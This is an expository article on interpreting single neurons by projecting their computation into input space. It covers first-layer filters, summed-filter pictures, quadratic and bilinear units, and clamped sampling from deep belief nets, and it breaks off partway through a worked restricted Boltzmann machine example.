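# Interpreting single neurons by projecting their computation into input space

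## What it means to show a neuron's computation as an input

A deep neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. A training algorithm adjusts the units' parameters until the network can perform a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. No designer decides what a unit in the middle of the network should compute, and people can rarely work out what it computes from its parameters alone. One family of methods represents what a unit responds to as an input, such as an image or a passage of text. These methods project the unit's computation into input space, the set of all inputs the network could receive.

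Researchers show a neuron's computation as an input because people can read inputs. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept into a domain that a human can make sense of. Images and texts qualify, but word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers, do not. An interpretation in this sense describes how a model's response depends on its input, not the mechanism inside the model.

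Neuroscientists worked this way long before deep networks existed. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from cells in its primary visual cortex, and found that oriented edges made one cell fire strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, take this experiment as the model for later work on artificial networks. Images that make a cell fire strongly are called its preferred stimuli, and the counterpart for an artificial unit is a preferred input, one that activates the unit strongly. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage over Hubel and Wiesel. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read every weight in it, while even a full map of the connections in a brain would show only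 which weights differ from zero.

### Units, layers and gradients

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function

ν(x) = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the list has 784 entries, one brightness value per pixel, and each possible image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The weight vector w has one entry for each entry of x. The weighted sum w·x is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so brightening a pixel raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The bias b is a constant added to the sum. The activation function σ, also called the nonlinearity, turns the result into the unit's output. In the oldest version, which goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, σ turns the unit on when w·x is at least −b and off otherwise.

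Two smoother choices of σ are the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−a)), maps any number a to a value between 0 and 1. ReLU, max(a, 0), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* explains that ReLU has largely replaced the sigmoid inside networks because the sigmoid is almost flat for large positive and large negative arguments, which slows training, while the slope of ReLU is always either 0 or 1. Neither function decreases as its argument increases.

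A unit's activation is the value it takes on a given input. Its activation before the nonlinearity is w·x + b, the value before σ is applied. Units in the first layer receive the pixels, and units in each later layer receive the activations of the layer before it. The forward computation is the pass from input to activations.

The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input is a list with one number per pixel. Each number gives the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel brightens slightly and the others stay the same. Together, the numbers point in the direction in input space along which the activation increases fastest. Training also uses gradients, but it varies the weights and keeps the examples fixed. To study a trained network, one keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. One can display this gradient as an image, but it is easy to read too much into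 it. Montavon and colleagues warn that it explains a change in the response rather than the response itself, so for a network that detects cars, it shows what would make this image more or less of a car, not what makes it a car.

### Why the first layer is easy

For a unit in the first layer, the input that activates it most follows from school geometry. The weighted sum equals ||w|| ||x|| cos θ, where ||w|| and ||x|| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Without some limit on x there is no maximum, since doubling an input doubles the sum. So fix the length of the input at some value ρ. The sum is then largest when cos θ = 1, that is, when x points the same way as w:

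x = ρw/||w||.

At this point w·x equals ρ||w||. For example, if w = (3, −4) and ρ = 1, then w has length 5 and the maximizing input is (0.6, −0.8), which gives w·x = 5. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same length as this input but give only 3 and 4.

The bias adds the same amount for every input, so it does not change which input activates the unit most. A nonlinearity that never decreases doesn't change this either, although ReLU can produce a tie, because if ρ||w|| + b is negative, the unit outputs 0 for every input of length ρ. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) maximises the activation before the nonlinearity, which removes the tie. It states the same result for the first layer, where the preferred input of bounded length is proportional to the weights.

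That is why researchers display the weights of first-layer units as pictures and call them filters. A filter usually has negative entries, which no real pixel has, so the display needs a convention, for example black for negative, grey for zero and white for positive. The best input also depends on the limit placed on x. If we limit each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 instead of fixing the overall length of x, the best input sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. For the weights (3, −4) that gives (1, 0), which no longer shows the relative sizes of the weights.

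In the first layer, the filter w gives more than the unit's preferred input. The unit's activation depends on an image only through the weighted sum, so two images with the same sum produce the same activation, however different they look. The picture of the filter, together with the bias b and the standard activation function σ, therefore determines the unit's response to every possible input. In general, no picture of a unit in a higher layer is this complete.

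The filters also tend to be recognisable. Erhan and colleagues report that networks trained on digits often have first-layer filters shaped like pen strokes, while networks trained on patches of natural images often have Gabor-type edge detectors, which are a few parallel light and dark bands that fade towards the sides. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image, the first-layer filters are small colour pictures. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show these filters for several well-known image classifiers in a lecture. AlexNet has 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 each have 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, all with three colour channels.

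How good or poor a network's first-layer filters look is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Erhan and colleagues trained a deep belief net, a generative model built from stacked layers, on patches of natural images. Its first-layer filters didn't look like the familiar Gabor filters, and the researchers write that they might have dismissed the model on that evidence. But the pictures they obtained for the second layer were a mixture of Gabor-like and grating patterns.

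### Where the single filter stops working

The weights of a second-layer unit attach to first-layer units, not to pixels, so they can't be viewed directly as an image. Voss and colleagues describe this problem for convolutional networks. A first-layer filter has three input channels, for red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as an image. A filter higher up has as many input channels as the layer below provides, often hundreds, and to interpret any of them one must first know what the corresponding unit responds to.

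If the network had no nonlinearities, every unit's computation could be shown as an input in the same way as a first-layer filter. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the first-layer filters, and let v be the weights of the second-layer unit. Without σ, and ignoring biases, the unit would compute v·(Wx), which equals (vᵀW)·x. The product vᵀW has one entry per pixel, so it would be a filter on the input, just like those in the first layer. The same would hold for units in every later layer. Such a network would gain nothing from its depth, since all its layers together would be equivalent to a single layer.

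With the nonlinearity in place, the unit computes v·σ(Wx), and Erhan and colleagues give its gradient for sigmoid units. The gradient is still a weighted sum of the first-layer filters, but the weight of filter i is now vᵢ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), where sᵢ is the activation of first-layer unit i. The factor sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 when the unit's weighted sum is 0 and about 0.0066 when the sum is 5. A filter's weight may therefore be almost forty times smaller for one image than for another, so the direction of steepest increase depends on the input.

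For ReLU, the change comes in jumps because each first-layer unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. According to the course notes *Neural Networks*, flat boundaries divide input space into regions, and inside each region the network behaves as one linear function with its own weights. A second-layer unit therefore has a valid filter in each region, but the filter changes from one region to the next. Any one of these filters describes the unit's behaviour near some inputs and may misdescribe it elsewhere.

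### The two-pixel unit

A very small network makes the difficulty concrete. Its input is a pair of pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂. Its first layer has two ReLU units without biases. One has the filter (1, −1) and computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive only when the first pixel is the brighter one. The other has the filter (−1, 1) and computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), positive only when the second pixel is brighter. A second-layer unit adds the two activations with weights of 1:

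y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Unit with filter (1, −1) | Unit with filter (−1, 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This unit detects a difference in brightness between the two pixels, whichever is brighter, and its activation equals the size of the difference. Brightening both pixels by the same amount doesn't change the activation. An account that mentions only the case where the first pixel is brighter is wrong about half of the unit's behaviour.

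No filter can express the correct account. Suppose that for some weight vector w, y never fell as w·x rose, as in a first-layer unit. The grey input (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its weighted sum is halfway between theirs, and its activation would have to lie between theirs too. But their activations are both 1, and the grey input's is 0. The direction (1, −1) does affect the activation, but the activation grows both ways along it from the grey line where x₁ = x₂, whereas people normally read a filter as meaning that activation grows one way only. The gradient shows this locally, since it is (1, −1) on one side of that line and (−1, 1) on the other.

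Units of this kind occur in trained networks. Erhan and colleagues report that some units in higher layers resemble complex cells, which are cells in visual cortex that respond to an edge regardless of its exact position or which side is dark. Voss and colleagues describe boundary detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond equally to a change from coarse to fine texture and from fine to coarse.

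### Three questions that a picture may answer

Showing what a unit computes has a clear meaning in the first layer. In higher layers, it can mean answering different questions, which papers have not always distinguished. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) notes that authors have used even the term "feature visualization" for quite different things.

*Which input drives the unit most?* Answering this means finding a maximum over input space, within some limit on the inputs, and it extends the first-layer result to higher layers. The standard method is activation maximisation, which searches input space, usually by following the gradient. For the two-pixel unit with pixels between 0 and 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie exactly for the highest activation. A method that returns only one of them gives a correct answer but leaves out half of what the unit does.

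The distribution p(x | unit on) describes which inputs x typically accompany the unit's activity. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(unit on | x) × p(x), where p(x) is how common each input is, regardless of the unit. One can estimate the distribution by collecting real inputs on which the unit is active or, in a deep belief net, by sampling from the model with the unit switched on. Suppose light always falls from the left in some collection of photographs, so that the first pixel is never darker than the second. Every input that accompanies activity in the two-pixel unit then has a brighter first pixel, although the unit would respond just as strongly to the reverse. Because the distribution depends on p(x), typical inputs can also contain features that play no part in activating the unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on a picture of a bird on a branch,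 where it is unclear whether the bird or the branch activates it. Olah and colleagues see the main advantage of searching for an input as separating the causes of a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with them.

One way to show a neuron's computation is to take a given input and mark which parts of it caused the response, often with a heatmap laid over the image. Olah and colleagues call this attribution, and Montavon and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for it, as opposed to "interpretation". On the input (0.9, 0.2), the two-pixel unit has an activation of 0.7, all of it through the filter (1, −1), because the first pixel exceeds the second by 0.7. On (0.2, 0.9), the unit responds because the second pixel exceeds the first by 0.7. You have to examine both inputs to learn that the sign of the difference is irrelevant.

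Two methods may therefore produce different pictures of the same unit without either being wrong. Erhan and colleagues found this in a network trained on digits. Averaging samples generated with a unit switched on gave images that looked like whole digits, while searching for the input that activated the unit most gave images that looked more like parts of digits. They suggest that the parts may show more accurately what the unit does, because a sampled digit also reflects the other units that helped produce it.

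## Adding up the filters of the layers below

The simplest way to draw a second-layer unit is to treat the first layer as if it had no nonlinearity. The second-layer unit has one weight vᵢ for each first-layer unit, and each first-layer unit has a filter wᵢ that we can display as an image. Multiply each filter by its weight and add the results pixel by pixel:

picture = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … = vᵀW,

where W is the matrix whose rows are the filters. A filter with a large positive weight shows up strongly in the picture, a filter with a negative weight shows up with light and dark exchanged, and a filter with a weight near zero hardly shows at all. The calculation takes one matrix multiplication and needs no images and no search. In a network without nonlinearities, vᵀW would be the unit's exact filter. In a real network it is an approximation, and researchers often add a second approximation by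 keeping only the few filters with the largest weights.

### Corners and contours in a sparse network

*Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2008) showed the second layer of a deep belief net in this way. The net consisted of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), generative models with one visible and one hidden layer and connections only between the two. The first RBM had 196 visible units, one for each pixel of a 14 by 14 patch of a natural image, and 400 hidden units. The second took the activations of those 400 units as input and had 200 hidden units. A penalty during training kept each unit's average activation low, near 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second. After training, most second-layer weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative, which suits a display that relies on the strongest connections.

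Each row of the display starts with a unit's weighted sum of first-layer filters, followed by the filters most strongly connected to that unit. The first-layer filters are short oriented edges. Some sums show edges lined up into a contour, and others show edges meeting at a corner or crossing.

Lee and colleagues then tested the units with angles made of two line segments, the same stimuli Ito and Komatsu had used when recording from V2, the second visual area of the monkey cortex. They moved each angle across the patch to find the position where each unit responded most, computing the activations forward through both layers. They left out units that responded most to random blurry patterns. They show full responses for four units, which they call fairly typical. Each of the four responded most when the angle lined up with its strongest first-layer filters. In the sparse network, 17% of the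 units had a preferred angle between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 2% in a network of ordinary RBMs and 22% of the cells that Ito and Komatsu recorded.

These percentages compare the network with a monkey's brain and are only weak evidence of whether the pictures are right. The finding about alignment is a better test of the pictures, because the measured responses don't depend on the summed filters. It is still a narrow test, because a set of lines and angles can show which angle a unit prefers, but not whether a quite different pattern would activate it more. A further experiment added single bars, arcs, circles and "tri-stars", in which three lines meet at a point, and many units again responded mainly to one kind of shape.

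A year later, *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) used weighted sums to display the units of a network that handles full-sized images. Erhan and colleagues describe how the method extends to a third layer. The picture of each second-layer unit is multiplied by the weight of its connection to the third-layer unit, and the results are added up, again using only the largest weights. In networks trained on photographs of one category, such as faces or cars, the second-layer pictures looked like parts of objects and the third-layer pictures like whole objects.

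The 2009 paper also measured how well a single unit's activation separates faces from motorbikes and cars, with 1 as a perfect score. The average score for faces rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. So third-layer units respond selectively to faces, but the score doesn't measure whether the details of any picture are right. A sum also can't express the effect of the pooling units between the network's layers. Each pooling unit is on whenever any unit in a small block of neighbouring positions is on. A higher unit therefore responds the same way wherever in the block a feature lies, but the summed picture has to show the feature in one place.

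### How many filters to keep

Erhan and colleagues object that there is no clear rule for how many filters to use, and that a picture made from very few can mislead because it ignores the rest of the layer. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng used only the top three filters for some of their pictures. Erhan and colleagues chose 100 by eye for their own networks, but the sums still seemed to show only parts of what they saw when they searched for the most activating input.

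Suppose, hypothetically, that a unit receives input from 400 first-layer units, with three weights of 1 and 397 weights of 0.1. The three large weights stand out, but their squares add up to only 3 of the total 6.97 for all the weights. If the first-layer units vary independently and by similar amounts, more than half of the variance in the unit's weighted sum comes from connections that a picture of only the top three leaves out.

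*Visualizing Weights* describes the same difficulty in image classifiers. The article usually focuses on the largest weights and leaves open how much of the computation is in the long tail of small ones. It suggests that the tail may matter for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One remedy is to train the model differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train a language model with most of its weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This makes the new model easier to interpret, and they also report preliminary results suggesting that the method can be adapted to explain existing models with ordinary, dense weights.

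### When the sum agrees with the gradient

Keeping every filter removes the problem of choosing, but not the problem of the ignored nonlinearity. To see how much that matters, take a second-layer unit whose activation before its own nonlinearity is

y = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …, with sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ·x).

The gradient multiplies each filter by its weight vᵢ and by the slope of its sigmoid, sᵢ(1 − sᵢ):

∇y = v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + v₂s₂(1 − s₂)w₂ + … = vᵀ diag(s(1 − s)) W.

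Here diag(s(1 − s)) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes. The gradient differs from the summed picture vᵀW only by this matrix, so the two point in the same direction if all the slopes are equal. Without biases, this happens at the input x = 0, where every sᵢ is 0.5, every slope is 0.25 and the gradient is vᵀW/4. The summed picture then shows the direction from the zero input that raises the unit's activation fastest.

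Elsewhere the summed picture and the gradient can differ greatly. Erhan and colleagues say that for the two to roughly agree, the first-layer units must not saturate, meaning that their activations must stay away from 0 and 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If one of two equally weighted units is saturated on some image, the summed picture still shows both filters equally strongly, but the gradient consists almost entirely of the other unit's filter.

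The sparse network of Lee, Ekanadham and Ng may not meet this condition, because its training penalty pushes the average activation of first-layer units towards 0.02. A sigmoid unit with that activation has a slope of 0.0196, about a thirteenth of the maximum. If a unit instead reaches this average by being almost fully off for most images and almost fully on for a few, it is saturated nearly all the time. The gradient for a given image therefore comes mostly from the few units that are partly active. This doesn't refute the corner pictures, which the measured responses support for some units, but the gradient argument adds little support.

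### A blank picture of a selective unit

The two-pixel unit, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), shows how badly the sum can fail. Both second-layer weights are 1 and the two filters are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the summed picture is

1 × (1, −1) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (0, 0).

The picture is blank, as it would be for a unit with no connections to the pixels, yet this unit responds whenever the pixels differ. Keeping only the strongest filter doesn't help, because the two filters have equal weights and either one alone accounts for only half of the unit's behaviour.

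The reason is the same as in the saturation argument. The sum would match the gradient only if both ReLU units were on at once, each with slope 1. But x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive, so at most one unit is on for any input, and the sum combines two filters that the network never uses together.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng's display would work better here than the sum alone, because it shows the strongest first-layer filters next to the sum. A reader would see a blank image followed by (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and could work out that either pattern activates the unit. This would be much harder with hundreds of connections.

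The same cancellation occurs in InceptionV1. *Visualizing Weights* computes "expanded weights" by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, ignoring the nonlinearities or replacing them with linear functions. It stops at an earlier layer instead of going all the way to the pixels. This often works well. For example, one unit receives its strongest input from units that distinguish black and white from colour, and the expanded weights show that together these connections detect an absence of colour in the centre of the image.

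Expanded weights are misleading for the boundary detectors in the same network. Some of a boundary detector's inputs respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and some respond to the reverse. A unit two layers back that responds to fine texture therefore excites the boundary detector in one arrangement and inhibits it in the other. These effects cancel when the weight matrices are multiplied, so the earlier unit appears to have no influence. The article suggests computing the largest gradient that can occur between the two units, computing the gradient on a particular example, or sorting the gradients from many examples into a few typical cases. All three methods account for the dependence on the input that the matrix product discards.

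### Units that respond to squares

Some nonlinear units do have an exact description in input space that comes from their weights alone. Replace each ReLU in the two-pixel unit by its square. Since only one of the two terms is ever positive, the result is

(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

Every term is a product of two pixel values, so a matrix with one entry for each pair of pixels holds the whole computation:

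(x₁ − x₂)² = xᵀQx, with Q = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

To read such a matrix, one finds its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and their eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (0, 0), so (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The eigenvalue of 2 means that the unit responds to a difference between the pixels, and the eigenvalue of 0 means that it ignores their common brightness.

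This description is complete. The input (0.9, 0.2) has a weighted sum of 0.7/√2 with the first eigenvector. Squaring that gives 0.245, and multiplying by the eigenvalue 2 gives 0.49, which is 0.7². The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the same picture represents both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the opposite filters no longer cancel. Squaring also preserves the order of the responses, so the same inputs most strongly activate this unit and the original two-pixel unit.

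Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, worked out this analysis for units of the form

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + f·x + c.

The matrix H plays the part of Q, apart from the factor ½, and f is an ordinary filter. When f is zero, the input of length r that activates the unit most is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length r. This is the counterpart of the first-layer result, except that the negative of the input does equally well. When f is not zero, the best input depends on r. For very small inputs it looks like f, and for very large ones it looks like the top eigenvector. For lengths in between, it has the form

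x = (λI − H)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number above the largest eigenvalue of H. Increasing λ makes x shorter, so repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the λ that gives the right length. The procedure yields the true maximum, which is more than one can generally promise for a deep network.

Berkes and Wiskott applied the analysis to units trained on 16 by 16 patches from a window moving, turning and zooming over natural images. The training favoured outputs that change slowly over time. One unit's top two eigenvectors were Gabor patterns, with the bands of one shifted a quarter of a cycle from those of the other. The two eigenvalues were nearly equal, so any mixture of the two patterns with the same length gives nearly the same response. Like a complex cell, the unit therefore detects bands of a certain orientation whatever their exact position, a property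 that no single filter could show.

When f is zero or small, Berkes and Wiskott advise treating the later eigenvectors as changes to the best input, not as pictures of what the unit detects. In the unit just described, moving 90 degrees from the best input along one such direction shifts the bands but leaves the response at 99.6% of the maximum. Moving along another direction turns the bands, and the response falls below 80% at 55 degrees. An eigenvector that looks like noise may still produce a recognisable change, such as a bend in the bands, when applied to the best input.

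Drawing a network's filters one by one can be misleading. Any quadratic unit is equivalent to a small network whose first layer squares its weighted sums, but many different sets of first-layer filters compute exactly the same function. Berkes and Wiskott randomly rotated one unit's filters, mixing those with positive weights among themselves and those with negative weights among themselves. The filters looked less orderly afterward, but the unit's output stayed the same for every input.

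For units that aren't quadratic, Berkes and Wiskott suggest a second-order Taylor approximation, which matches the function's slope and curvature near a chosen input. This would not help with the original two-pixel unit, which is linear and has no curvature on either side of the line x₁ = x₂. The approximation doesn't exist on the line itself because the function has a kink there.

### Bilinear layers

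Quadratic units returned in a form that researchers can use in modern networks. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x). With w = v = (1, −1), the product is (x₁ − x₂)². In general it equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, where wvᵀ is again a matrix with an entry for each pair of inputs. An output of the layer adds up many such products, so one adds up their matrices with the same weights. Only the symmetric part of the total affects the output, and its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

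output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + ….

This is still a sum over the layer below, but it stays exact because it adds matrices of pixel pairs, whereas the older method adds filters.

Pearce and colleagues trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer and displayed the eigenvectors for each class as images. If there is a linear step between the pixels and the bilinear layer, one can multiply it through and still display the eigenvectors this way. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret, but generally matched signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a clothing classifier, the top eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.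 Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per class were large enough to matter, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

They also tried a task where they knew the right answer. A classifier had to output "true" if an image of a digit resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark swapped. This resembles the two-pixel unit on a larger scale, since either of two opposite patterns should produce the response. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was enough to complete the task. The researchers therefore recovered the rule without using any images. However, they used a bilinear network trained for the purpose, and they note that their method does not work on the architecture of the original puzzle.

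An exact picture can still be unclear. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. In classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained without it, the top eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, also found clearer features after training with noise or with a penalty on large weights. The outlying pixels are still informative, because they show that the network has overfitted.

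The exactness also holds for only one layer. If a second bilinear layer takes its input from the first, its outputs contain products of four pixel values, which a matrix of pixel pairs cannot represent. Pearce and colleagues also found that bilinear layers did marginally worse in language modelling than the usual alternative when both had the same amount of data. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, try to avoid such losses with a modified quadratic activation function, and report performance competitive with the best current functions.

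*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the quadratic idea to features of a network's activations instead of single units. A standard sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, needs two features for a concept that lies along both w and −w. One quadratic feature is enough, but it cannot distinguish w from −w. For example, a quadratic feature that measures the difference between two pixels gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same value, so it cannot replace the first-layer unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which responds only to (1, 0).

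## Sampling inputs from a deep belief net with one unit switched on

A sum of filters shows how a unit connects to the pixels, but not which pixels tend to be bright together in real images. A deep belief net (DBN) models those combinations because it learns to generate images like its training data. One can hold a single unit on while the net generates images, then look at what the images have in common. These images are samples from p(x | unit on), the distribution of inputs when the unit is on.

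### The restricted Boltzmann machine

A DBN is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), and the visible units of the bottom one are the pixels. In the basic version every unit, visible or hidden, is either 0 or 1. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, defines the energy of a combination of pixels x and hidden states h as

E(x, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ.

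Here aᵢ is the bias of pixel i, bⱼ is the bias of hidden unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The probability of the combination is

p(x, h) = exp(−E(x, h))/Z,

so combinations with low energy are common. A positive weight lowers the energy when the pixel and the hidden unit are both on, which makes that pairing more likely. Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all combinations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can add up all the terms one by one for a network of realistic size, since 784 pixels and 500 hidden units have 2¹²⁸⁴ combinations.

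Fortunately, sampling doesn't require Z. If the pixels are fixed, switching on hidden unit j changes −E by bⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ, whatever the states of the other hidden units, because there are no connections within a layer. The odds of "on" against "off" are the exponential of that number, so

p(hⱼ = 1 | x) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid. The same argument with the layers exchanged gives

p(xᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(aᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ).

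*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that this independence is specific to restricted Boltzmann machines. If hidden units were connected to each other, the probability that one is on would also depend on the states of the others. A sigmoid unit uses the same formula as hⱼ in the forward pass, so in a single RBM, a hidden unit's activation is exactly the probability that the unit is on, given the image.

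The two formulas are enough to generate images by alternating Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts with random pixels, draws a state for every hidden unit given the pixels, then draws a state for every pixel given the hidden units, and repeats. After enough iterations, each image appears with a frequency close to its probability under the model, p(x). The number of iterations needed depends on how well the chain of states mixes, meaning how readily it moves from one kind of image to another. Hinton notes that mixing slows as the weights grow during training.

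### Stacking RBMs into a deep belief net

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a deep belief net (DBN) one layer at a time. They first trained a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) on the images. They then froze its weights, computed its hidden units' activations for every training image, and trained another RBM on those activations. They trained each further layer the same way, on the activations of the layer below.

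In the finished net, only the top two layers still work as an RBM, with influence running in both directions. The layers below them generate downwards only. For a net with three hidden layers, the model is

p(x, h¹, h², h³) = p(h², h³) p(h¹ | h²) p(x | h¹).

The factor p(h², h³) is the distribution defined by the top RBM, and the other two factors are the sigmoid formulas for sampling a layer given the one above it. In a standalone RBM, the bottom weights also help determine the probability of each hidden state h¹. In the DBN, the higher layers determine that probability, and the bottom weights are used only to generate an image from h¹. To generate an image, one runs Gibbs sampling between the top two layers until the chain converges, then samples down once through the remaining layers to the pixels.

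### Clamping a digit label

Hinton and colleagues used this procedure to see what their net had learned about handwritten digits. The net had 784 pixel inputs, two layers of 500 hidden units and a top layer of 2,000. The top RBM also included ten label units, one for each digit, alongside the upper layer of 500, so it learned which labels go with which hidden states. After further training that adjusted all the layers together, the net misclassified 1.25% of the test images, slightly fewer than the 1.4% Hinton and colleagues cite for a support vector machine.

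To see the net's version of a particular digit, they clamped the labels, holding that digit's label unit at 1 and the other nine at 0 throughout the sampling. All the other units in the top two layers were free to change. They ran 1,000 iterations between samples, passed each sample down to the pixels, and displayed ten of the resulting images for each digit. Another display starts from random images and shows the state every 20 iterations, so readers can see the chain settle into the clamped class. *Explanation of the digit movies*, a note accompanying animations of the same net, says that even 300 iterations from a random start are not quite enough for the chain to find the right region every time.

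Hinton and colleagues describe the images as what the top of the net "has in mind", and write that they do not mean "mind" as a metaphor. In their view, the generated image shows an outside world in which the net's internal state would be a correct perception, but researchers can use the method without accepting this view.

Samples from a label unit are easy to check because we know in advance what the unit means. If clamping the label for 4 had produced pictures of 7s, something would clearly have been wrong with the net or the sampling. We can't check samples from a hidden unit this way, because we are using them to find out what the unit means.

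### Clamping a hidden unit

Erhan and colleagues adapted the procedure to hidden units, and call it sampling from a unit. For unit i in layer j of a DBN, it works as follows:

1. Keep the first j layers of the net and discard any layers above them. Layers j−1 and j now form the top RBM.
2. Give the units of this RBM random states, but set unit i to 1.
3. Draw new states for all units in layer j−1, given the states in layer j.
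4. Draw new states for all units in layer j except unit i, which stays at 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Every 100 iterations, take the current state of layer j−1 and pass it down through the lower layers to the pixels. This gives one image.
6. Display the images in a row, or average them to estimate E[x | hᵢ = 1], the mean image given that the unit is on.

Only one unit is clamped. The others in its layer continue to switch on and off, and over many iterations they take on the states they typically have when the clamped unit is on, which makes the samples look like complete images.

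The number of samples is essentially the only setting to choose in clamped sampling. A summed picture requires choosing how many filters to include, and a search for the most activating input requires a step size and a stopping rule. However, clamped sampling is efficient only if the chain mixes well, which Erhan and colleagues acknowledge doesn't always happen. DBNs have some advantage in mixing. *Deep Tempering* (2014) notes that the top RBM in the 2006 digit net moved easily between digit classes, whereas models with a single hidden layer tend to get stuck.

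The method also needs a net that can generate samples. Erhan and colleagues could not use it on their stacked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct corrupted images and don't define such a sampling procedure. They also could not use it on a DBN after supervised fine-tuning, the usual last step in making a classifier, because fine-tuning changes the weights without preserving the generative model. They therefore compared the methods on DBNs trained only with unsupervised learning.

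### A worked example with two pixels

An RBM with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough that we can calculate its probabilities exactly, without sampling. Both pixels have a bias of −2, so they are usually off unless a hidden unit turns them on. Hidden unit A has a bias of 0 and weights (4, 0), so it connects only to the first pixel. Hidden unit B has a bias of −3 and weights (3, 3).

Clamp A to 1. Adding up exp(−E) over both states of B gives each image a weight of

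exp(2x₁ − 2x₂) × (1 + exp(3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3)).

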